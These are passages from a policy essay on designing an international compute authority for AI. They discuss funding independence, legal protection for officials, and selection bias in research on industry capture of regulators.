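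Independent funding involves a similar trade-off. A fee on every chip would stop any one state from threatening the budget, as the United States did at the OPCW, but it would also give the authority more revenue when companies sold more chips. A fixed annual charge, shared among many states and firms, would avoid that.

Legal protection came too late for José Bustani, so a compute authority's senior officials should stay in their posts until an independent tribunal approves their dismissal. The tribunal would have to work quickly, because an official who had taken bribes could otherwise keep signing decisions for months.

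### How far these cases can be trusted

Researchers tend to study bodies that someone has complained about. Suppose industry captures 10 of every 100 decisions, and researchers examine 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Capture would appear in 8 of the 17 decisions studied, or 47 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research with this weakness. The researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles written around large AI events. This approach works well for listing the methods companies use, but it provides little evidence of how often those methods fail. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the most successful secret influence never becomes a known case.

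Haselmann and colleagues avoid part of the problem by covering every major issue in two rounds of talks, whether or not it caused a scandal. In 119 cases a regulator's largest bank opposed the proposal, and in 83 of those, about 70 percent, the regulator did not. This may reflect everyday influence more fairly than the famous cases do, but it probably overstates regulators' independence somewhat, because the researchers assumed that a regulator had not objected if they could find no record of its position.

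The predictions about writing the specification, setting the threshold and inspecting data centers rest on many similar disputes, but those about refusing permission are closer to guesswork, because no international body has ever had to decide every week whether an industry may keep running.
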